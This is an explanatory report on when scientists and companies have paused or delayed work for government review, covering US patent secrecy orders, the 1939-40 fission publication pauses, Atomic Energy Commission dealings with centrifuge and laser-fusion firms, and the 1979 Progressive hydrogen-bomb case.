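# When private developers have paused or delayed work for government review

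## What counts as a pause for government review?

A pause for government review occurs when scientists or a company hold back work so that a government can examine it first. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers, biologists and AI companies have all been asked to do this, from the eve of the Second World War to 2026, often when no law plainly required them to agree. The question is when developers who could have gone ahead have waited for a government to review their work.

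Government review here means that a state body, or a committee that advises one, examines the work before it proceeds or reaches the public. A company that delays a product to run its own safety tests has not paused for government review. Neither have scientists who agree among themselves to stop, unless a state body helps decide when they may resume.

The work is nearly always dual-use, meaning it has ordinary uses but could also be used for military purposes or to cause serious harm. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026), a law review note on patent secrecy, gives several examples. The V-2 missile, which killed thousands of people, also helped put people on the moon. Scientists who wanted to detect nuclear tests rediscovered the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm now used in much of civilian signal processing. A list that US patent screeners used in 1971 to identify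 inventions of military interest included solar generators and inflatable boats. States so often want to review dual-use work rather than ban it because a ban would also prevent its ordinary benefits. And because the work has ordinary uses, developers may not know they have made anything dangerous until an official tells them.

### Three kinds of delay

A voluntary pause is a delay that the developer could lawfully have refused. Suppose, for example, that a chemist at a family firm finds a cheaper way to make a pesticide and notices that one step would also help someone make a nerve agent. She sends her manuscript to the defence ministry and waits two months for comments, although nobody has ordered her to and no official has hinted at consequences.

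Suppose a software firm is about to sell a program that finds faults in power-station controls. An official asks for six weeks to study it and mentions that government lawyers are considering whether it needs an export licence. The firm postpones the launch. Like the chemist, the firm could lawfully have refused, but the possible licence requirement gave it an added reason to agree. A pause under threat is a delay that no order requires, made while officials have a power they could use or are proposing a new one.

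A compelled hold is a delay required by an order, a licence rule or a court. For example, an engineer may apply for a patent on an infrared sensor and receive a legally binding order from the patent office to keep the design secret.

Real cases can be hard to assign to one of these kinds, partly because they change over time. A developer may begin by asking for advice and end up under an order. The engineer likewise chose to apply for the patent before being put under an order. Developers can also have mixed motives. The software firm may have been worried about power stations all along, and its managers may not know whether the remark about licences changed their decision. Both sides also often have reason to describe a forced delay as voluntary, because it makes the company look responsible and lets officials avoid a fight over their authority.

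Uncertainty about the law makes it even harder to tell a voluntary pause from a compelled one. Officials may hint at a power that a court would not uphold, and a developer without the money or appetite for a lawsuit may treat the hint as an order. The most workable test is what the law, as it stood on the day of the request, would have allowed the government to do if the developer had refused. Applying this test still requires judging which threats count. Any legislature can pass a new law, so if the mere possibility of legislation counted as a threat, no pause would be voluntary. A threat should count only if it involves an existing power that could plausibly reach the work in question, or a proposal that somebody in office is pushing.

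### What a developer can hold back

A developer can delay a publication, an experiment, a sale or release, or the training of a system. Each kind of delay prevents something different and has different drawbacks.

Holding back a publication keeps existing knowledge from spreading. One common form is prepublication review, in which authors show a manuscript to a government body before they publish it. The authors usually risk losing credit, since a rival may publish the same result first. Holding back an experiment prevents the knowledge from being produced at all and avoids the risk of a laboratory accident, but the scientist has to go without the result instead of just announcing it later.

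A company that delays a sale or release loses revenue and customers. It can also take partial steps that are rarely possible with a scientific paper, such as supplying a few trusted buyers during the review or selling a weaker version. Training an AI model means fitting it to large amounts of data, which takes a great deal of computing power. Delaying training, like putting off a biology experiment, postpones the capability itself, though the company keeps paying for computers and staff. If the company trains the model on schedule and delays only its release, the capability already exists, so employees can use it and thieves can try to steal it.

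### The powers a state holds in reserve

A pause is made under threat, rather than voluntarily, when the government has a power it could use if the developer refused to pause. The main powers described below are those of the United States, where most of the cases took place.

The best-documented kind of pause is the secrecy order, which forbids a patent applicant to disclose an invention. Patent law requires applicants to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so publishing a patent on a weapon could show others how to build it. The US government issued its first secrecy orders in the First World War, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the wartime system into peacetime.

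The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* treats government and private inventions differently. If the government has a property interest in an invention, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order when the head of the interested agency thinks disclosure "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the Commissioner must first form the opinion that disclosure might do harm and open the application to the defence agencies, and one of those agencies must then conclude that it would. An order lasts for a year, but in peacetime the agency that sought it can have it renewed every year without limit. The applicant may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly breaks the order faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison or both under the U.S. Code, and may also forfeit the patent.

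Orders vary in strictness. The mildest type permits wide use of the technical data and blocks only disclosures that would be unlawful exports, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025). A stricter type puts the application under the rules for classified material. A general order covers whatever the other two do not.

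In the latest count, *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026) reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force. Hansen, a patent attorney, adds that none had come up in more than 25 years of practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's figures for the five fiscal years to 2024.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
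|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Private inventors received 76 of these 674 new orders, about one in nine. The jump in 2024 came from orders on other inventions, and the Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of that year's orders. Hansen counts 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

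Few applicants challenge a secrecy order. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order and about twenty to modify one or permit some disclosure. Challenging an order in court is even harder. Two inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles sued the Air Force, arguing among other things that the order had violated their freedom of speech. The Air Force replied that the government had already lifted the order, so the injury was in the past, and the court agreed that it could not hear that claim. Nestor calls this a Catch-22 because inventors can say very little about their invention until the order ends, and then they no longer have standing to challenge it. The inventors settled their claim for compensation for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

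However, the power applies only to people who seek patents. It does not cover a scientist who publishes without applying for one, or a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets. Patent law also lets inventors publish first and apply within a limited period afterwards, by which time an order has little left to protect. The penalties are for disclosure and unlicensed filing abroad, so an order can stop a paper, or a sale that would reveal the design, but officials cannot use it to control an experiment or a training run.

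Information can be Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear weapon and nuclear material information, even if nobody has filed a patent application. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954: all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has removed from the category. The definition covers only these subjects, but it applies no matter who produced the information, which is why lawyers describe such material as "born secret". A physicist with no government contract and no access to secret files could in principle create Restricted Data. In practice, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the Secretary or Deputy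 Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether privately generated information falls into the category, and they may not delegate the decision.

Export controls cover far more subjects. They require a licence to send listed technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national at home, which is called a "deemed export". A laboratory with international staff can therefore need a licence before some of its own employees may see its work. For a company that sells and hires worldwide, a licence requirement can come close to an order to stop. This is why measures such as the 2026 export-control directive to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, are significant. Export controls restrict open science much less, because US rules do not require a licence for most published research.

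A government that funds research can attach conditions to the money. It may require grant holders to submit certain experiments for approval or to show manuscripts to officials before publication. Scientists can decline the grant, but a university laboratory that depends on public funds may have little practical choice. A company with private investors can ignore such conditions unless it also wants government money.

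The US First Amendment limits all these powers when they affect speech. A prior restraint is an official order that forbids a communication before it takes place, and American courts are more skeptical of such orders than of punishment afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that a government could stop the publication of the sailing dates of troop transports in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and wrote that any system of prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity".

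Nestor infers from the second case that if the government could not block the release of documents it had written and classified itself, it should have more trouble silencing a private inventor whose idea never belonged to it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The Pentagon Papers concerned a political debate and the press, and some technical details might do enough harm to overcome the presumption. Nestor accepts that the Invention Secrecy Act as a whole may be constitutional for that reason, even if particular orders are not. At least one judge has ruled for the government on such grounds, in the 1979 case over *The Progressive* magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb.

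This uncertainty gives officials a reason to request a pause rather than order one. A request that a scientist accepts avoids setting a precedent, while a court's decision to strike down an order would weaken the threat in every later case. The constitutional limit is strongest for a manuscript and much weaker for an experiment with a dangerous substance or the sale of a machine, which courts more readily treat as conduct.

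### What to ask of each case

The first questions are who asked and what power backed the request. Sometimes the developer approaches the state. A letter from a military agency carries a different weight from the same letter from a colleague. The agency's power matters even if nobody mentioned it, as long as the developer had reason to know of it.

Pauses also differ in how long they last and how much harm they do. A month's delay may be trivial for a journal article but ruinous for a product with a close competitor. Measuring a delay requires a starting point, because a review that begins while authors are still revising a paper may add no delay. A pause that officials describe as brief can also grow if nobody has set an end date.

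Cases where developers refused to pause deserve as much attention as cases where they agreed. If nine laboratories wait and a tenth publishes, the nine have delayed their work and the secret is out anyway. If a developer refuses and isn't punished, that is also good evidence that the others were free to refuse. Refusals are easy to miss, because a developer who quietly ignores a request may leave no record of it.

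The last question is what the review changed. Reviewers may ask for cuts, restrict who can receive the work, stop it entirely, or let it through unchanged. If a manuscript comes through unchanged, the reviewers may have looked closely and found nothing dangerous, they may have barely looked, or the authors may have removed the sensitive parts before sending it. To tell which happened, we need some record of what the reviewers saw and what they asked for, and governments often keep that secret.

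## Did physicists hold back fission results before the law required it?

American physicists held back fission results before any law required them to, but it took two attempts. In early 1939 a small group tried to get laboratories in four countries to stop publishing them, but the plan collapsed within weeks. In 1940 a committee of scientists began screening papers for American journals, and this time physicists complied. Some of the withheld papers did not appear until 1946.

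Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann produced it in December 1938 by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in most nuclei. Physicists immediately wondered whether a splitting nucleus would also release neutrons. If the neutrons from each fission caused more than one further fission on average, the resulting chain reaction might make a power station or a bomb possible.

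### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. He took out a British patent on the idea and had the government keep it secret. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats the patent as an attempt to control what others did with the idea. Another historian, Alex Wellerstein, told Katja Grace that Szilard mainly wanted to interest the British military (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and the mechanisms he then had in mind would not have worked. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

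When Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939, he wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep any work on neutrons secret. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while he thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

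On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group working on fission. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and that he would cable if they decided anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and mentioned his own fission experiments, but said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

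Szilard and Fermi had meanwhile found the same thing in separate experiments at Columbia. The two teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that "after all this is a democracy" and agreed to follow the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

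Then they learned of the French note. Fermi concluded there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would largely determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought the Americans could pressure Joliot by continuing to withhold their results, since they could read his but he could not read theirs. Unable to agree, they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

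While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends turned the request into a workable scheme. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled it to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promptly promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and that anybody could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also seen neutrons from uranium, agreed to withhold future papers.

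### The French refusal

The French team answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Carnegie group's work. Szilard replied that the report concerned delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect of fission, and repeated the request. Joliot answered that he wanted to publish. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true value of about 2.5, and the journal published it on 22 April.

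The press report was only one of the team's reasons. Weart, drawing partly on the members' later recollections, writes that Joliot disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them more easily. The team also expected nuclear power to come long before a nuclear bomb, and feared losing the money to develop that power if somebody else published first. They doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question.

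Joliot's condition was reasonable, but he overestimated the competition. Only his group and the one at Columbia were then doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between the two might have kept the neutron count unpublished for some time.

Pegram decided that Columbia should publish as well. According to Szilard, Pegram's decision was based partly on a misunderstanding. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia results in confidence. When Rabi found that Goldhaber knew the results, he inferred that they had leaked. The *Physical Review* printed the papers in its issue of 15 April, so the hold lasted less than a month.

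The second French paper almost immediately prompted George Thomson, a British physicist, to warn his government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, it led Georg Joos to write to the education ministry and, independently, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to write to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

No government had asked for the 1939 pause or offered to review the papers. Pegram had put Fermi in touch with the US Navy in March, but the Navy only asked to be kept informed. In October President Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped the committee would deal with secrecy, and he suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. By April 1940, the only answer he had received was an admiral's suggestion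 that the scientists might censor themselves.

### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a committee to control publication. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academy of Sciences that organises scientific advice to the government, and he made the proposal at one of the division's meetings. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The resulting committee, under the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart, covered every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. In Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled presenting the subcommittee's subject as isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium.

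An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the other members, collected their opinions and told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee released some papers as harmless and proposed circulating sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers so that work could continue. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the parent committee, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*.

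Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary". Weart writes that physicists ran it without government participation, which is not quite right, because Briggs was a federal official and Smyth lists him as a member of Breit's subcommittee. The government also reorganised its own uranium committee in June 1940, and five of the six members of Breit's subcommittee sat on that too. The uranium committee recommended which research the government should pay for, so a physicist who defied the censors might soon have needed the same men's support for a contract. Physicists therefore had more to lose by refusing than the word "voluntary" suggests. The pause was still voluntary, since no order required authors to comply, and neither Smyth nor Weart describes anybody using contracts as a threat.

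### What the physicists withheld

Szilard had begun by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long set of calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the editor not to print them until further notice. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

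A month later Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard about a short paper he had written on uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Most fission research concerned the rare form, uranium-235, because slow neutrons split it easily. Turner argued that uranium-238 could absorb a neutron and turn, in several steps, into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He thought the idea was too speculative to do harm. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret and implied that officials were already organizing an effort to withhold papers, although the government had declined to start one. Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

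The first step of Turner's process was published anyway. On 15 June the *Physical Review* carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced element 93, now called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had not seen the connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped win support for the screening plan. Breit was only then writing to editors, so the letter shows less about how well his committee worked than about the risk of not having one, since authors could not be relied on to spot the danger in their own papers.

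In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that he had held during the war and was about to publish, as APS News reported in *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of them announced the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted those two in January and March 1941, about five years earlier. Tate's list covers only one journal and does not separate papers that Breit's committee stopped from those that authors held back on their own. No complete count of the papers physicists withheld exists.

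Even then Tate was unsure whether he needed permission. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, told him that the papers belonged to their authors and that neither they nor Tate had any legal duty to consult anyone. But Tolman warned that something in the papers might breach the Espionage Act and advised him to ask an army official first. Congress had not yet created the Restricted Data category, which would later have applied to much of this material. Tate published the plutonium papers in April 1946. Their authors got the credit, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

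### Why the second attempt worked

The war explains most of the difference. According to a history published by NIST, the successor to the Bureau of Standards, control of American journals took effect only after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway. By the time Breit's letters reached editors, the French army was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that six months earlier "I should have been opposed to any such procedure", but that the country was now essentially on a war footing.

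The war also led scientists in France, Britain and Germany to stop publishing on fission from September 1939. They included Joliot in Paris, who had refused to stop earlier that year. An American who withheld a paper in 1940 was much less likely to see the same result appear from there. Joliot had said that a pact would work only if every laboratory joined, and the war came close to meeting that condition without one.

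Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, which made an agreement easier to enforce within the United States. But this did not solve the problem of foreign rivals. Tate had joined the 1939 effort too, and he had no control over what Joliot sent to *Nature*.

Protecting credit also mattered, but it cannot explain why Szilard's attempt failed and Breit's succeeded, because Weisskopf's cable had also offered to preserve priority. The bigger change was in who was asking. Szilard had no permanent post in 1939, and many colleagues found him difficult. Breit wrote on behalf of a national scientific body, and he told Weart that he left Szilard off his list of advisers because of prejudice against Szilard. The field was so small that the physicists Breit did consult, including Fermi, Eugene Wigner and Harold Urey, were among those most likely to produce sensitive results,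 so they could help run the system that restricted them.

The committee had to rely on goodwill only briefly. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium research projects, together worth about $300,000. Smyth writes that war work soon left almost no papers reaching the committee. TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) reported that nearly three in four physicists were working on military problems and that some technical journals had shrunk by half. Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, from individuals censoring themselves, to screening by journals, to secrecy under civilian agencies and finally under the Army. The "complete cooperation" that Smyth praised is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since most of the scientists who might have objected later had taken government work.

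### Did secrecy slow the German programme?

The strongest evidence that they did concerns graphite. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. Slow neutrons cause fission more readily. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured the absorption of carbon and found it extremely small, which meant that graphite, a common form of carbon, would work. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had ruled in favour of publishing a year earlier, asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did.

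German scientists did their own experiments later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The figure was not obvious, since French and British scientists also considered carbon an unlikely choice and Soviet scientists at first did not seriously consider it.

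However, a correct number would not have been enough to give Germany a bomb. Its scientists would have had to trust an American measurement over their own and then find very pure graphite. The Nuclear Museum notes that Szilard had to work with suppliers to deal with boron impurities in the graphite. The Germans would also have needed to build a reactor, realise that it could make plutonium, and extract enough for a weapon. In a case study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems more likely than Weart's view. Weart shows that the physicists withheld useful information, but his argument for a large effect depends on Germany overcoming several other obstacles.

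The physicists also could not hide the basic idea. It was common knowledge in 1939 that fission had brought an enormously destructive bomb closer, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986) by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens. The physicists could still protect measurements and methods, such as the carbon figure and Turner's route to plutonium.

Their silence may also have alerted the Soviets to American work on a bomb. The Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes undergoes fission without being struck by a neutron, and they reported this in the *Physical Review* in 1940. No American response appeared. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb programme, later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. His remark comes from a book by the American physicist Herbert York, quoted on the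 blog of the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books. As a later recollection, it is weak evidence of how much the silence influenced Soviet decisions. But the inference was sound, because researchers in an active field rarely all stop publishing at once unless someone has asked them to.

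## What happened when companies built technology the state wanted to control?

Most companies complied, usually in exchange for something they needed, such as secret data, permission to continue or the goodwill of a major customer. The clearest refusal came from *The Progressive*, a magazine, in 1979. A court stopped it from publishing an article for almost six months, until a newspaper made the order pointless. In the nuclear cases, officials were often unsure that the law let them control private work at all, so they tended to bargain with companies instead of testing their powers.

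### Private centrifuge research

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235, which reactors and bombs need. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop the method. This worried the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the US nuclear programme, because a centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide. The Commission warned that building a secret one would "not be too difficult", according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

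But the Commission could not easily turn the companies away. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and the US government wanted American firms to win nuclear business abroad. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, described what followed in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

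A company with an access permit from the Commission could see the government's classified centrifuge data. In return, it had to follow the Commission's security rules, hand over all the technical data it produced, and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. Staff noted at first that a company could avoid these terms if it didn't want the government's data. The Commission then closed that gap with its April 1961 rule, which applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired".

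Companies could therefore still choose whether to work on centrifuges, but the rule required any such work to be under the Commission's control. The Commission implied, but avoided saying openly, that any centrifuge research would produce Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, even if the researchers had never seen a government document.

The companies had agreed to give the government their findings in exchange for access to its secret data, but by 1964 it no longer needed the findings. The Commission's own contractors were so far ahead of private industry that its staff proposed ending the companies' access. Under the proposal, companies could have continued their own research but would have needed a permit to share the results.

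The staff also considered forbidding private parties to share or receive secret centrifuge data. They rejected this because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation. Instead, the Commission privately showed its draft to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented utilities and equipment makers. The Forum initially raised practical objections, especially that the Commission might let trade secrets reach competitors. The staff rewrote the draft to address these objections.

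Lawyers outside the industry were harder to satisfy. In 1965 Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department doubted that Congress had meant to control private research, because he would have expected it to state such a drastic step explicitly. The department accepted the rule the next year on condition that the Commission remove the rule's references to criminal penalties. When the Commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called its legal basis "fragile support" for such a restriction, and the American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint on speech. After another revision, even the Forum pointed out that no law expressly gave the Commission this authority. The commissioners referred the question to outside lawyers again in January 1969 and never issued the rule.

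The government kept its monopoly on uranium enrichment in these years. In August 1973, Abajian and Fishman wrote in *Physics Today* that three government-owned plants still produced all enriched uranium. Secrecy was one obstacle for private companies, which would also have had to compete with plants the government had already built.

### KMS and laser fusion

Later in 1969 the Commission dealt with a company that had already produced work the Commission considered secret. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, was a consultant to KMS Industries, a Michigan company run by Keeve Siegel. He had been calculating what happens when a powerful laser strikes a tiny pellet of heavy hydrogen. The beam vaporises the surface, which flies outward and drives the rest of the pellet inward. If this compresses and heats the fuel enough, its atoms fuse and release energy.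 Brueckner and Siegel hoped to build small fusion reactors, but the Commission was concerned because compression is also central to the design of a hydrogen bomb.

Brueckner told the government about his results in October 1969, according to Scienceline (2015). In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he recalled applying for patents to protect his position, on the advice of the Commission's director of classification. In any case, the law required anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy either to report it to the Commission or to file a patent application within 90 days. Commission officials also told Brueckner that his work was classified and that he had to stop.

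Siegel and Brueckner took the matter to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, agreed to let the work resume. The Commission used a no-cost contract, under which the government paid nothing and the company accepted the government's secrecy rules. The choice was awkward because the Commission's general counsel had criticised the same method two years earlier: "Control by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method of governing." But it solved a legal problem, since a company that had signed a contract would have difficulty arguing that Congress had never given the Commission power over it.

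Brueckner's papers suggest that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen and that nobody who had worked on military lasers could join, though he did not remember either condition when Wellerstein asked. He assumed that the company had also needed permission to publish.

Brueckner thought the Commission had been strict but fair, and said it delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less friendly impression. The delay may have been longer than Brueckner remembered, since Siegel did not form KMS Fusion, the subsidiary that did the research, until 1971, though some of the time before then probably went into raising money and hiring staff.

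KMS paused under threat and had only limited choice. In a November paper, the Atomic Energy Commission (1970) maintained that its classification rules bound all citizens, including those with no government sponsor. KMS could have challenged this claim, which the Commission's own members had not been confident enough to put into a regulation, but its case would have been a poor test. Brueckner had consulted at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953, knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and later accepted that this knowledge might have influenced his designs. He had also done his early calculations with government money, so the government could argue that the ideas were not entirely private. KMS also had reason to avoid a fight because it needed security clearances.

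The Commission was also reviewing a competitor's work, since it owned the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, which had far more money for laser fusion than KMS did. A Los Alamos physicist accused Brueckner of stealing the laboratories' ideas, but Brueckner said he had not known of any earlier secret work there.

The secrecy rules also affected who could announce what. In May 1971 an Atomic Energy Commission panel recommended gradual declassification (*Final Report of the Laser Classification Panel*, 1971). That November a Commission official, Robert Hirsch, told Congress that lasers could make a pellet implode, apparently the Commission's first public disclosure of the idea. Two Livermore scientists presented their calculations a month later. Brueckner first spoke publicly about his own work in April 1972, according to Physics Today. When the Livermore group published a paper in *Nature*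 that September, he was upset that it included points secrecy had kept out of his own papers. KMS had patent applications to support its claim to the ideas, but one that Brueckner filed in July 1970 did not become a patent until October 1981.

Despite the restrictions, KMS produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States on 1 May 1974, a sign that some of the fuel had fused. In *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), Elmer Staats, the head of Congress's audit office, reported that private investors had paid for all the work up to then. The company announced the result on 13 May, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974).

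When KMS stopped in 1969, it received only permission to continue. It got its first federal contract, worth $350,000, in February 1975, after it had shown that it could do useful work, so the money was not a reward for having stopped. By February 1978 its federal funding had reached about $22 million.

KMS never built a reactor, and secrecy is a poor explanation for that too. Brueckner said that the company's calculations had underestimated the laser energy required by a factor of about a thousand. The Energy Department eventually assigned the national laboratories to show that laser fusion could work, while KMS made fuel pellets and ran supporting experiments.

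### An enrichment process that became secret

The government went further with SILEX, a private process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Energy Department, which had taken over the Commission's classification work, used the Atomic Energy Act to classify privately generated information about the process. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the department's director of classification, remembered at least one other such case, which involved a similar laser method. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that the government had also considered some of KMS's technology classified. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, first described SILEX as the only case of its kind, then published a correction.

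Classification legally barred SILEX's developers from sharing the classified information freely, but it did not by itself forbid them to continue the research. They also had less to gain from bargaining than the centrifuge companies of 1961, which had at least received access to government data.

Officials sometimes approached companies first. Weston-Dawkes said "there's a long history of us going out to people" in the private sector whose work might need a classification review. In a 1972 notice, the Commission had also told "any person" who demonstrated a way of separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, to notify it and receive instructions on secrecy. Such a rule helps a government find out about private work early, but only if inventors know about the rule and choose to obey it.

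### The Progressive refuses

*The Progressive*, a magazine published in Madison, Wisconsin, had much less to gain from cooperating. It did not need secret data or a government contract, and officials wanted to suppress information it planned to sell. In early 1979 it planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a reporter with little scientific training. Morland had read public sources and questioned government scientists, and he maintained that everything in the article came from information lawfully in the public domain. The government asked a federal court to stop publication.

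Government lawyers argued that even Morland's original ideas could be Restricted Data. They conceded that some of the facts were available in scattered sources, but said no public source correctly described the design as a whole. The magazine replied that the information was already public and that the Act was too broad and vague to be constitutional.

On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication of the article while the case continued. He reasoned that most judges would choose people's right to stay alive over freedom of the press if they had to choose between them. The injunction made the delay compulsory, whereas the government had not needed to seek a court order against any of the centrifuge companies or KMS.

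The order failed because of a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons who was not part of the case. In 18 pages addressed to three members of Congress and sent to several newspapers, he argued that the Energy Department was holding Morland to a stricter standard than its own scientists. The department classified the letter, and the Justice Department tried to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. On 16 September another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published it in full. The government then dropped its case because it could no longer keep the information secret. The French physicists had also ended the 1939 pause by publishing.

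The government had also weakened its own position by suing, because the suit publicly confirmed that the article was broadly accurate. Officials normally refuse to say whether an article about weapon design is accurate, but to win the injunction, Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that Morland had correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon.

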